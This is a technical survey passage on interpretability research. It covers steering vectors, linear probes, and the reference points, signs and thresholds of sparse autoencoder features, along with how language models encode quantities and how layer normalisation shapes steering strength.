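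Steering worked better for behaviours whose individual activation differences pointed in similar directions. The average length of these differences, divided by the length of their mean (the steering vector), measures how much they cancel out. This ratio was about 2 for the behaviours that were easiest to steer and above 4 for the hardest. If all the differences had the same length, ratios of 2 and 4 would mean average cosine similarities with the steering vector of 0.5 and 0.25. Steering also worked better when the two groups of activations overlapped less along the steering vector.

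The thesis concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of the behaviour, but one of its experiments complicates this explanation. The experiment compared seven ways of writing the training prompts, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. Prompts with instructions but no answer attached produced differences that agreed so closely that ten pairs were enough for a stable vector, yet the resulting vectors were no more reliable on average. High agreement may therefore indicate that a behaviour is easy to steer, but increasing the agreement may not make steering work.

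Linear probes could separate the two groups even for behaviours that were hard to steer, but the study measured this separation on the same 1,000 activation vectors it had used to fit the probes. Because each vector had 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe could normally have separated the groups even if the labels had been random. The probes would need to be tested on new examples to determine whether they had found the behaviour.

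### Telling the causes apart

At least four things can make the directions for a concept diverge, and the size of the angle between them isn't enough to tell which is responsible.

If law is correlated with French in the data, a probe for French may subtract law as noise, and the mean difference may include it. A researcher can check the mean difference by recomputing it on equal numbers of legal and non-legal texts in each language and seeing whether it changes. To check the probe, they can multiply it by the covariance of the activations, as Haufe and colleagues proposed. If the result points along the mean difference, correlated variation accounts for the angle between the probe and the mean difference.

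Sadeghi and Becker encountered the second problem when they studied a third concept, "unknown", defined by questions for which none of a model's six answers was correct. The models had declined to answer most of these questions, so the mean difference mainly separated refusals from correct answers. Adding it made the models decline 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where they had been giving inconsistent wrong answers. In Qwen and Gemma, the probe did this about as well as the mean difference. They didn't test a direction estimated only from wrong answers, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the refusals.

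To isolate the effect of the training objective, a researcher would keep the layer and the labelled texts fixed and change only what the vector is trained to do. The benchmark of Wu and colleagues comes close to this. They used the same examples to train a probe and a second vector meant for both detection and steering. The probe scored 0.098 on steering and the second vector scored 0.543, a gap that can't come from the concept or the model. For a dictionary feature, the researcher would also have to check the label by measuring the feature's effect on outputs, without using the texts that produced the label.

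The layers after the intervention matter too, because a concept can remain readable after the rest of the network has stopped using it. In LLaMA, the best AUC for truthfulness was 0.946 at layer 10 and 0.937 at layer 28. Over the same range, the steering effect of the mean difference fell from 0.455 to 0.011, measured as the change in the log-probability margin between the true answer and the best false one. We can test this explanation by computing the gradient g of the output with respect to the activation, since a small step v changes the output by approximately g · v. If g · v predicts which directions steer best, the differences in steering come from what the later layers respond to.

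Finally, the concept may not have a single direction. Low agreement between individual differences could be a sign of this, but random variation between texts also lowers agreement. Averaging over more examples removes that variation, so vectors estimated separately for legal texts and recipes should converge if they represent one direction for French. If they remain apart, and each steers well only in its own context, then French has several directions. The study of unreliable steering provides only part of this evidence. Its vectors for seven prompt types were each based on 250 pairs, enough for a stable estimate in most cases, yet vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07. But some prompts ended before the answer and others after it, so the model was doing different computations when the study recorded its activations.

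Intervening on several directions at once can provide further evidence. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three nearly orthogonal features in Qwen that all affected philosophical language. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three sometimes kept the outline of a recipe and replaced its content with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 for equally strong pushes in random directions and none of 360 for other sets of three features. In Llama, however, suppressing a single feature with the same total force damaged the text about as much as suppressing three. Researchers therefore have to match the total force before they can attribute an effect to the combination of directions.

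## Where is zero, which sign counts, and when is a feature on?

Knowing a concept's direction isn't enough to tell which texts lack the concept. Suppose r is a unit vector for French, and the average projection onto r is 7 for French texts and 3 for other texts. A researcher who wants to remove French from an activation h might subtract the whole projection, replacing h with h − (r · h)r. Every text then projects to 0, which is 3 below the usual value for non-French texts. Replacing h with h − (r · h)r + 3r instead moves every text to 3.

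| Edit | Non-French text, starting at 3 | French text, starting at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Set the projection to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set the projection to 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Add the mean difference, 4r | 7 | 11 |
| Subtract the mean difference, 4r | −1 | 3 |

The mean difference doesn't show where zero lies. If we shifted every activation by the same vector, both averages would move and the difference would still be 4r. Whether an overshoot matters depends on the later layers. A neuron that responds only to projections above 5 gives the same output for 0 and 3, but a neuron that responds in proportion to the projection would receive an unusual value.

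### Linear and affine descriptions

Strictly, a linear function has no constant term, while an affine function can have one. Setting the projection to 0 is a linear edit, and setting it to 3 is affine. *MAxBench* (2026) makes the same distinction for subspaces, treating a linear subspace as an affine subspace whose offset is the origin. *Representation Surgery* (2024) studies edits of the general affine form Wh + b, where W is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) found that an affine account of refusal in chat models was better than a purely linear one.

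The baseline of 3 could have at least two sources. All activations might share a fixed offset that projects to 3. The sum formula would then still hold if we measured activations from the offset instead of from the origin. In the Anthropic update that distinguished addition from scaling, Olah noted that a bias can shift the zero point for all features in this way. The baseline might also come from other features. With overlapping directions, an English contract scored 2.67 for French because of its legal content. If all the non-French texts in a sample were such contracts, the baseline would be 2.67, but if none of them had legal content, it would be 0.

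A single shared offset is also more restrictive than a separate baseline for each concept. If the offset is b, the baseline for a concept with direction rᵢ must be rᵢ · b. In d dimensions, we can choose b to match any baselines for d linearly independent directions. Those d baselines determine b, and therefore the baselines for all other concepts. So when there are more concepts than dimensions, separately measured baselines may not fit any single b.

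### Where a dictionary puts zero

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation h as Dz + c, so the bias c is its output when every coefficient in z is zero. The other bias, b in z = ReLU(Uh + b), affects when each coefficient becomes positive. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a version in which the encoder first subtracts c from the activation, so the encoder and decoder both use c as their origin.

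Many researchers also subtract the average activation before training, as in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, subtracts the mean and also uses the learned biases. Zero then means "average" rather than "absent". If 10% of texts are French, the mean projection in our example is 3.4, and centring puts the other texts at −0.4. If half of the texts are French, the mean is 5, and centring puts the two groups at −2 and 2. The non-French texts now look like the opposite of French, although the model hasn't changed.

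Training can move c away from the mean. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the best c is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. This result is for an idealised dictionary that reconstructs activations perfectly and, subject to that, keeps the sum of its coefficients as small as possible. In one dimension, the geometric median is the ordinary median. If 10% of the texts are French, the median is 3, so zero does mean absence.

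But if 60% of the texts are French, the median is 7. With zero placed there, the coefficients for 100 texts add up to 40 × 4 = 160, compared with 60 × 4 = 240 if zero is placed at 3. The dictionary with the smaller total gives French texts a coefficient of zero and has a feature for *not* being French. Which state counts as the feature therefore depends on how common each one is in the training data.

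Researchers who remove a dictionary feature have to account for this reference point. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) removes the information along a feature's direction by setting the activation's value along that direction to the value of the decoder bias c, instead of to zero.

### What is the reverse of French?

A feature can be treated as a line, which extends both ways from the reference point along r, or as a ray, which extends only in the direction of r. Steering with −r assumes that the negative half of the line is meaningful, but most sparse autoencoders allow only non-negative coefficients and so describe features as rays. If r represents "French", the direction alone doesn't determine whether −r represents "English", "not French" or nothing.

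Suppose a network represents French as (1, 0, 0), English as (0, 1, 0) and German as (0, 0, 1). The mean difference between French and English texts is (1, −1, 0). Subtracting it from a French text gives (0, 1, 0), which is English. Subtracting it from a German text gives (−1, 1, 1), which includes English and German and has a negative French value that the network never produces. So the reverse of this vector means "English instead of French" only for French texts. If the researcher had compared French with a mixture of other languages, the reverse would have pointed towards that mixture.

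A reversed ray can still have a sensible effect. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found a dictionary feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on many kinds of errors in code. Holding its coefficient at three times its maximum made the model report an error in correct code. Holding it at minus five times its maximum made the model respond to code with a misspelled variable by predicting the output that the correct code would have produced. When an extra input line was added to the end of the prompt, the model also rewrote the function without the bug, though this depended on the prompt's details.

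The dictionary never assigns negative coefficients, so its training didn't determine what a negative coefficient would do. The result might mean that the negative end of the direction represents "this code is correct". However, Templeton and colleagues suspect that many features represent different kinds of errors, and a large negative push might cancel traces of the bug that belong to those other features. Holding the coefficient at zero would be a useful comparison. If that were enough to make the model ignore the bug, there would be no need to assume that the negative end represents correct code.

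### Opposite directions, unrelated features

In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the direction opposite one feature often represents a different feature. One network was trained to store five features in two dimensions. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network represented the four most important features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in exactly opposite directions, and dropped the fifth. The features were independent random numbers, so the two in a pair were unrelated.

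The simplest case has two features in one dimension, with directions 1 and −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂. A later neuron can read the first feature with ReLU(h), and another can read the second with ReLU(−h):

| x₁ | x₂ | h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both readings are correct when only one feature is active, because the ReLU turns the unwanted negative value into zero. They fail when both features are active, and in the last row we can't distinguish "both present" from "both absent".

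The ReLU is essential here because each feature corresponds to one ray rather than to the whole line. Shi and colleagues report that as the two features become sparser, a ReLU readout comes to explain almost all of the variance in each, while the best linear readout explains only half. That half is the squared correlation between h and either feature. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and both have variance σ², then h has variance 2σ² and its covariance with x₁ is σ², so their squared correlation is σ⁴ / (σ² × 2σ²) = 1/2.

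### Concepts with two poles

Sentiment is better suited to a whole line, since positive and negative reviews are opposites with a neutral point in between. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that non-negative coefficients force a dictionary to split such a concept into two entries or lose one of the opposites. Their method keeps the k coefficients with the largest magnitude, whatever their sign. In pairs of sentences that differed in a single word, one of its features had a positive coefficient for "man" and a negative one for "woman". Across four language models, the signed dictionaries reconstructed activations better than the non-negative ones at most levels of sparsity.

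*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found this advantage only on synthetic data, where allowing negative coefficients reduced the reconstruction error by about 30–40%. On activations from a language model and a vision model, it increased the error. The paper suggests that differences in training may explain the disagreement with earlier work.

Even a clear improvement in reconstruction wouldn't show that a concept has two poles. A signed dictionary could rebuild h = x₁ − x₂ perfectly with a single entry, even if the two ends of that entry stood for unrelated features. To tell a two-poled concept from a pair of unrelated features, a researcher has to examine the texts at each end, check whether the middle is neutral or merely empty, and find out how later neurons use the two sides.

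Non-negative dictionaries can also contain pairs of opposed features that describe a single variable. Sun and colleagues studied dictionary features that are active on more than 10% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B. Many of them, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens, came in pairs with nearly opposite encoder vectors and nearly opposite decoder vectors. The pairs were not an accident of training, because when they removed the subspace that these features spanned and trained a new dictionary on what was left, it learned almost no features that were active this often.

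Dorrell explains why the pairs appear. A one-dimensional variable that sits at its minimum more than half of the time has its median there too, so it needs only one ray. A variable that is active more often has values on both sides of its median, so a non-negative dictionary needs two opposite rays. For example, position in a sentence would split into "earlier than usual" and "later than usual", neither of which means that position is absent.

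Some of the pairs that Sun and colleagues found don't have fixed poles. The two members of one pair at layer 12 seemed to track facts about casinos and the search for a buyer in one text, but healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards each member and asked a language model judge which member the new text resembled more. The judge called 4% of cases unclear when it saw examples from the same context, and 71% when the examples came from other contexts. The directions might stand for a general property that nobody has identified, or they might temporarily mark whichever topic is current. In the second case, the sign would distinguish two topics within a text, but neither sign would have a permanent meaning.

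### How a dictionary decides that a feature is on

Once the zero point and sign are settled, a small positive value might still be noise. Suppose that the non-French texts in our example range from 1.5 to 4.5 around their average of 3, and the French texts range from 5.5 to 8.5 around 7. A ReLU feature with reading direction r and a bias of −3 has its zero at the average non-French text, but it would be active on many texts that aren't in French. A bias of −5 would silence all of those, but it would also lower the coefficient of the average French text from 4 to 2. The bias determines both where the feature starts counting and what it ignores. (Training can make up for the lower coefficient by lengthening the reading vector.)

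JumpReLU separates these two jobs by setting any score below a threshold θ to zero and leaving higher scores unchanged. With a bias of −3 and θ = 2, every non-French text gets zero, and the average French text keeps its coefficient of 4.

TopK keeps the k highest scores for each input and sets the others to zero, so it has no fixed threshold. Whether a feature is "on" depends on the other features' scores as well as its own. When k is 2, a French recipe with a French score of 4 counts as French if at most one other feature scores higher. A French contract with the same score doesn't count as French if its legal and financial features both score 5.

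Zhu and colleagues derive all three rules from one minimisation problem. For a score u, the feature's coefficient is the v ≥ 0 that minimises ½(v − u)² plus a penalty for using the feature. If the penalty is λv, the best coefficient is u − λ, or zero if that is negative, which is a shifted ReLU. If the penalty is λ for any nonzero coefficient, keeping u adds a penalty of λ and dropping it adds an error of u²/2, so keeping it is better only when u exceeds √(2λ). This gives JumpReLU. A limit of k nonzero coefficients, with no other penalty, gives TopK. With λ = 2, a score of 3 becomes 1 under the first rule and stays 3 under the second, while a score of 1.5 becomes zero under both. The cut-off therefore depends on how strongly the researcher chooses to encourage sparsity, as well as on the model.

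Researchers sometimes add another cut-off afterwards. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses a TopK dictionary, but when it measures how common features are, it counts only coefficients above the median of all positive ones, which excludes about half of the activations that survived TopK. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) describes the choice of threshold as a trade-off between the number of interpretable features and their quality, so a feature count is hard to interpret unless the threshold is also given.

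A threshold can also make a list of active features less additive than the activations themselves. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tested dictionaries on synthetic data designed so that features add linearly. When two features occurred together, almost every active dictionary entry had also been active for one of them alone. But some entries that had been active for one feature alone were missing, possibly because combining the features pushed them below the ReLU threshold. The effect was mild.

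### What weak activations mean

Moving a threshold usually exchanges one kind of error for another. Anthropic defines a feature's specificity as the probability that the concept is present when the feature is active, and its sensitivity as the probability that the feature is active when the concept is present. Machine learning researchers usually call these precision and recall. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are French. With a low threshold, a feature might be active on 95 French texts and 95 others, for a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%. With a higher threshold, it might be active on only 60 French texts and 2 others, which would raise specificity to 97% and lower sensitivity to 60%.

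Templeton and colleagues measured specificity for four easily described features. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activating texts per feature matched the feature's label. Texts that activated a feature strongly matched its label consistently, but texts that activated it weakly matched less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, also activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. They list several possible reasons, including the model's uncertainty, loosely related ideas, interference, flaws in the dictionary and a slightly wrong label. They also found that rounding small activations down to zero can improve specificity without much increase in reconstruction error. This suggests that the weakest activations contribute little to the reconstruction, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

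High specificity doesn't show that a feature is active whenever its concept is present. Anthropic later had Claude 3.5 Sonnet search 160,000 short passages for the same concepts, and found enough examples to test three of the four features. These features were inactive throughout most of the passages that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated as highly relevant. The "brain sciences" feature, for example, did not respond to a passage about the growth of nerve fibres. Other features were active in some of the passages that these features missed, and one feature for the history of tourist attractions was active in every passage rated 9 or 10 for that concept. An inactive feature is therefore poor evidence that the model being studied hasn't represented the concept.

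Low sensitivity might only mean that the label is broader than the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided labels by giving a language model 15 texts that activated a feature and asking it to write ten similar ones. They tested a million-entry dictionary for Gemma 2 2B this way. Most features did well, but of 1,347 features that had scored high on interpretability, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts and 23 on no more than a fifth.

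Human judges rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate an interpretable feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it, so the failures were not obviously worse examples. The sample favours simpler features, because Tian and colleagues excluded features that were very rare or that stopped activating when the text was shortened. Larger dictionaries also had lower average sensitivity. One known cause is that a specific feature such as "algebra" can activate in place of a general one such as "math", which then stays at zero on texts about algebra.

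Weak scores are also a problem for directions found with labels. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, projected the tokens of images and texts onto concept vectors. In one image dataset, even at the best layer, only about 40% of a concept's tokens scored higher than 98% of the tokens from images without the concept. Yet most images that contained the concept had at least one token that scored this high.

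On a standard set of photographs, using only the highest token scores to detect a concept in a whole image gave an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for detection from the average token. Adding scores from below the top 5–10% of the concept's own tokens made detection worse. A low score on one token is weak evidence that the concept is absent from the image, so anyone claiming that a feature is "on" has to specify whether they mean on one token or in the whole input.

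Forcing every feature to be either on or off may not remove the ambiguity. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) did this in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* by restricting coefficients to 0 or 1, mostly in transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. One feature without this restriction responded to documentation inside Python code in the top 70% of its range and to various unrelated texts below that.

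Binary features were easier to interpret on average but reconstructed the output less accurately. Some of them were active on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, whereas no ordinary feature was active on more than 10%. When Quirke and colleagues weighted features by how often they were active, the ordinary ones scored slightly better. They suspect that information from weak activations had moved into the very frequent features.

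## What does distance along a direction measure?

Restricting dictionary coefficients to 0 or 1 made reconstruction less accurate, so the size of a coefficient must contain information that presence alone doesn't. That information can differ between directions. If one text's activation projects to 3 on a direction and another's projects to 6, the second text might have more of some property, or the model might be more confident that the property is present. The projection might also be the value of a quantity, such as a city's latitude. Or the larger number might matter only because later layers respond to it.

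### Four meanings of a larger projection

Emotions provide the clearest cases of a property getting stronger. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) studies vectors for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an example from Anthropic, a user says they have taken a certain dose of Tylenol and asks for advice. As the claimed dose rises to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector becomes more active just before the reply and the "calm" vector less active. But the prompts differ only in one number, so a direction for large numbers, or for confidence that the dose is dangerous, could produce the same rise. Prompts in which a larger number means less danger can rule out the first alternative.

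Other directions do seem to track confidence. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes one where the projection just before a model answered predicted whether the model would call its answer correct, with an AUC above 0.75. The projection also dropped when the model changed course with words such as "Wait". But even "confidence" is ambiguous. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's stated confidence and the accuracy of its answers lie along orthogonal directions.

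A large projection need not have a large effect on the output. Suppose an activation has a projection of 10 onto one feature's direction, where the output changes by 0.01 per unit, and a projection of 2 onto another's, where the output changes by 0.5 per unit. Removing the first feature changes the output by about 0.1, and removing the second changes it by about 1. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes the same point about methods that rank dictionary features by their statistical link to a behaviour. A feature with a higher score doesn't necessarily have a larger effect when a researcher edits it.

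### Presence-coding and value-coding

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto and colleagues define a presence-coding feature as a yes-or-no variable that a linear classifier can recover, such as whether a token is the word "cat". A value-coding feature is a number, such as a coordinate, that a linear function of the activation approximates. The definitions overlap, because if latitude is linearly decodable, so is "north of 40 degrees". To show that networks compute with the numbers themselves, Prieto and colleagues trained two small networks on tasks that require numerical values.

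The first network received pairs of cities from the 1,000 most populous in the United States and had to choose which of eight compass directions led from one to the other. Subtracting coordinates solves this task, so the design encouraged value-coding. A linear probe fitted on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98, meaning that its predictions explained 98% of the variation. The second network added whole numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, as on a clock. It represented each number as an angle, encoded by its cosine and sine.

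Prieto and colleagues then replaced parts of each representation with their average and measured accuracy:

| Part of the representation kept | Compass directions | Addition modulo 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.94% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding subspace | 93.16% | 93.99% |
| Everything except that subspace | 22.43% | 3.11% |

The value-coding subspace took up less than a tenth of the dimensions, so this is good evidence that both networks rely on these quantities. The other dimensions still contributed, because removing them raised the average loss, which also penalises low confidence in correct answers, from 0.05 to 0.29 on the map task and from 0.0001 to 0.16 on addition.

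### What doubling does to a quantity

Value-coding is hard to reconcile with "intensity as scaling", one of the two properties in the Anthropic update. Suppose n is a direction for latitude and a network represents New Orleans, at 30 degrees north, with the component 30n. Doubling this component gives 60n, the latitude of Oslo, rather than a more intense representation of New Orleans. A city on the equator would have no component along n, just like a text that mentions no city.

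If the feature is really "northness", whether 60n has twice as much of it depends on where zero lies. Doubling 10 °C gives 20 °C, but on the Fahrenheit scale the same two temperatures are 50 and 68. Doubling makes sense for a population or a distance, which have a natural zero. For calendar years and Celsius temperatures, only differences have a meaning independent of where zero is placed.

Scaling is harder to interpret for angles. If a direction stores a cosine, a value of 0.4 stands for an angle of 66 degrees. Doubling it to 0.8 changes the angle to 37 degrees, and doubling 0.7 gives 1.4, which isn't the cosine of any angle. If the network stores both the cosine and the sine, 60 degrees is (0.5, 0.87), and doubling that gives (1, 1.73), which is off the unit circle. Prieto and colleagues use the cosine example to illustrate their doubts about scaling.

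Whether the doubled vector is a problem depends on how it is read out. The ratio of 1.73 to 1 still corresponds to 60 degrees, so a readout that uses only the ratio would be unaffected. In modular addition, an idealised network could score each candidate answer c by cos(a + b − c), where a, b and c are the angles for the three numbers. This score is a sum of products, each containing either cos a or sin a once. Doubling cos a and sin a therefore doubles every score, so the same answer still scores highest, with more confidence. In a circular code, length can therefore represent something else, such as certainty.

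A single quantity can also keep its value when its vector is doubled, provided the representation includes a fixed part. Let u be the direction for "this is a city" and n the direction for latitude, and represent New Orleans as u + 0.3n. Doubling gives 2u + 0.6n, and the ratio of the n part to the u part is still 0.3. Prieto and colleagues suggest that language models may combine a city's presence and coordinates in roughly this way. Latitude would then correspond to an angle and intensity to a length, as Olah's definition requires. But reading out the latitude would mean dividing one part by the other, which isn't a linear operation.

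### Places, dates and birth years

The best-known evidence that language models represent quantities comes from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave Llama-2 models the names of places, people and works, and fitted linear probes to predict locations and dates. In the 70-billion-parameter model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.84 for the death years of historical figures and 0.36 for places in New York City. Nonlinear probes were only slightly better on some datasets and slightly worse on others.

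Gurnee and Tegmark point out that presence-coding features could produce the same result. If the model had a yes-or-no feature for each country and no representation of latitude, a probe could give the French feature a weight of 46 and the Spanish one a weight of 40. It would then place every French city near the centre of France. The geography would be in the weights the probe learned from the researchers' labels.

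To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole countries when fitting the probes. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was, so random guessing would give 0.5. For cities and landmarks in countries the probe hadn't seen, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe usually put these countries in the right position relative to others but not in the right absolute location. Leaving out a century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. Gurnee and Tegmark considered these results weak evidence for real coordinates, because features for larger regions or periods could also explain them. They also found that holding a single "time neuron" at different values changed the decade that the smallest Llama-2 model predicted for a song, a film and a book.

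Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, tested interventions more systematically. They asked Llama 2 13B when the philosopher Karl Popper was born, while pushing its activations along a direction that predicted birth years. Without a push, the model gave the correct answer, 1902. As they increased the push, the answers were:

| Strength of the push | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
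|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year given | 1902 | 1929 | 1964 | 1968 | 2012 | 2012 |

The answers are in the right order but unevenly spaced. The first push has no effect, while the step from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 44 years. When Heinzerling and Inui pushed the population of Zittau, a German town, upwards from 40,000, the answers levelled off at 1.3 billion and then at 7.5 billion, the populations of China and the Earth. They call such representations monotonic, because a larger push gives a larger answer, though not by a fixed amount per unit of push. The jumps may partly reflect how often particular numbers occur in text, so the internal scale could be smoother than the answers.

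The directions also affected other quantities. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between the push and the answer averaged 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for other properties. The gap was larger in the 13-billion-parameter model, at 0.85 against 0.58. Some overlap is reasonable, since people born later also tend to die later. But Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the smaller model partly uses a shared direction for "small" and "large", which it converts into years or metres depending on the question.

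### Is the scale logarithmic?

On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios take up equal distances, so 10 is as far from 20 as 100 is from 200. Human perception works roughly this way, since according to Weber's law, the smallest difference a person can notice is a fixed proportion of the stimulus. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tested whether language models have the same kind of scale. He recorded activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, and for durations and distances, in versions of Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. He then compared the distances between activations with those predicted by linear and logarithmic scales.

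The logarithmic scale fitted better than the linear one in both models, for all three kinds of quantity and at all 16 layers in the main analysis. For numbers in Llama, the rank correlation with the predicted distances was 0.93 to 0.96 for the logarithmic scale at the best layers, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear scale.

One possible explanation is that small numbers are more common in text, so a model benefits from telling them apart more precisely. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, derive this for an idealised scale. Let φ(n) be the position of the number n, p(n) its frequency and φ′(n) the spacing of numbers near n. If the total length is fixed and the readout has constant noise, the average precision, ∫p(n) log φ′(n) dn, is highest when φ′(n) is proportional to p(n). If p(n) falls as 1/n, φ(n) grows as log n.

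The actual frequencies don't quite match. Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers in web text and found that frequency fell as n^(−0.77). The same derivation gives φ(n) ∝ n^0.23, which makes the distance from 100 to 1,000 about three times the distance from 1 to 10. The two distances are equal on a logarithmic scale, and Cacioli's measurements were very close to logarithmic. At least in this simple account, word frequencies could therefore explain only part of the compression.

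A logarithmic pattern of distances also doesn't establish that one direction stores the logarithm. Suppose that a model represents 1, 10 and 100 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The points for 1 and 10 are 1 unit apart, as are the points for 10 and 100, while the points for 1 and 100 are 1.41 units apart. These distances are in the same order as the differences between the numbers' logarithms, and projecting the points onto (1, 1) recovers the logarithm up to a scaling factor. But the step from 1 to 10 is perpendicular to the step from 10 to 100, so no single vector corresponds to multiplying by ten. Cacioli claims only that the distances are compressed, not that the model stores a logarithm as a single number.

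To test whether the models use such a direction, Cacioli fitted a probe for log magnitude and pushed activations along its direction while the models compared two numbers. His preregistered test failed. It used digits, which the models compared almost perfectly, so a push had little room to change the answers. In an exploratory follow-up, Llama compared expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", with 78.6% accuracy. At layer 5, the push changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times the effect of random directions. At layer 23, where the distances were most logarithmic, the push had only 1.22 times the effect of random directions.

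This suggests that the layer with the clearest scale isn't the one that Llama uses for comparison, but the evidence is limited. The difference between layers was much smaller in Mistral, where the ratios were 2.85 and 2.29. The probe also had 4,096 weights and only 26 numbers to fit, so many other directions would have fitted equally well. Pushing along one direction also can't rule out that layer 23 uses magnitude nonlinearly.

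The results for durations and distances are harder to interpret. Both models compared them at chance level despite the logarithmic pattern, but the questions mixed units such as seconds and minutes, and "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" had quite different activations. Cacioli had planned to switch to single units if this happened but didn't. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) offers a possible mechanism, in which a model tracks the log difference between the numbers separately from the log difference between the units. For 120 seconds and 3 minutes, these are log(120/3) = 3.69 and log(1/60) = −4.09. Their sum is negative, so 3 minutes is longer. A model that weighted the two parts slightly wrongly would make mistakes even if it represented both well.

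### What layer normalisation removes

Most transformers normalise a copy of the residual stream before an attention layer or MLP reads it. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the coordinates from each one, then divides by their standard deviation. The squared coordinates now sum to d, the number of dimensions, so the result always has length √d, as *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) shows. Learned weights then rescale the coordinates, but doubling the original vector doesn't change the output because the standard deviation doubles too.

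*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) explains that layer normalisation's mean subtraction removes everything along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). A feature stored only along that direction would therefore disappear. Every other feature keeps a consistent direction, but *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) shows that normalisation divides its coefficient by σ, which depends on the whole activation.

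We can see the effect in the French contract from earlier, with orthogonal directions, a French value of 3 and a law value of 6. For simplicity, we use RMSNorm, a common variant that skips the subtraction and only rescales the vector to length √d, here √3.

| French and law before | French and law after |
|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | 0.77 and 1.55 |
| 6 and 12 | 0.77 and 1.55 |
| 3 and 12 | 0.42 and 1.68 |

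Doubling both values changes neither reading. Doubling only the law value barely raises the law reading, which can't exceed √3, or about 1.73. But it cuts the French reading almost in half, although the text is just as French as before. The next layer receives something closer to each feature's share of the activation than to its absolute value. A researcher who fits a probe to the stream before normalisation can therefore recover differences in length that don't reach the next layer.

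Length still matters in the residual stream, because layers add their outputs to the original vector and not to the normalised copy. An addition of length 5 can turn a vector of length 10 much more than it can turn a vector of length 100. But to become more confident in its output, a model has to change the direction of its final activation, because normalisation would undo a change in length alone.

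Much of the information in an activation can survive when the relative sizes of its coordinates are discarded. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports an experiment on four models that replaced each coordinate of the final activation with its sign, 1 or −1. The models kept 56–94% of their top-five accuracy, the rate at which the correct next token is among the five highest-ranked predictions. The paper concludes that signs carry the content and magnitudes carry the confidence, although the accuracy lost in some models suggests that magnitudes also affect which token ranks highest.

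### How large is a steering dose?

Because later layers respond to relative magnitude, the coefficient of a steering vector means little without the length of the activation. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested coefficients of up to 5,000 in a Gemma model but only up to 500 in a Qwen model, whose activations were shorter. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead measures strength as a fraction of the activation's own length. If h is the activation and v is a steering vector of length one, it replaces h with

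h + c‖h‖v,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and c is the strength.

If v is perpendicular to h, the new vector has length ‖h‖√(1 + c²). After normalisation, the component along the steering direction is c/√(1 + c²) of the total length, and the component along the original activation is 1/√(1 + c²). Both are 0.71 at c = 1, but at c = 4 they are 0.97 and 0.24. Increasing the strength fourfold therefore raises the concept's component by just over a third and shrinks what the model had represented about the text by about two thirds. This helps to explain why steering often works best at moderate strength and damages the output at high strength.

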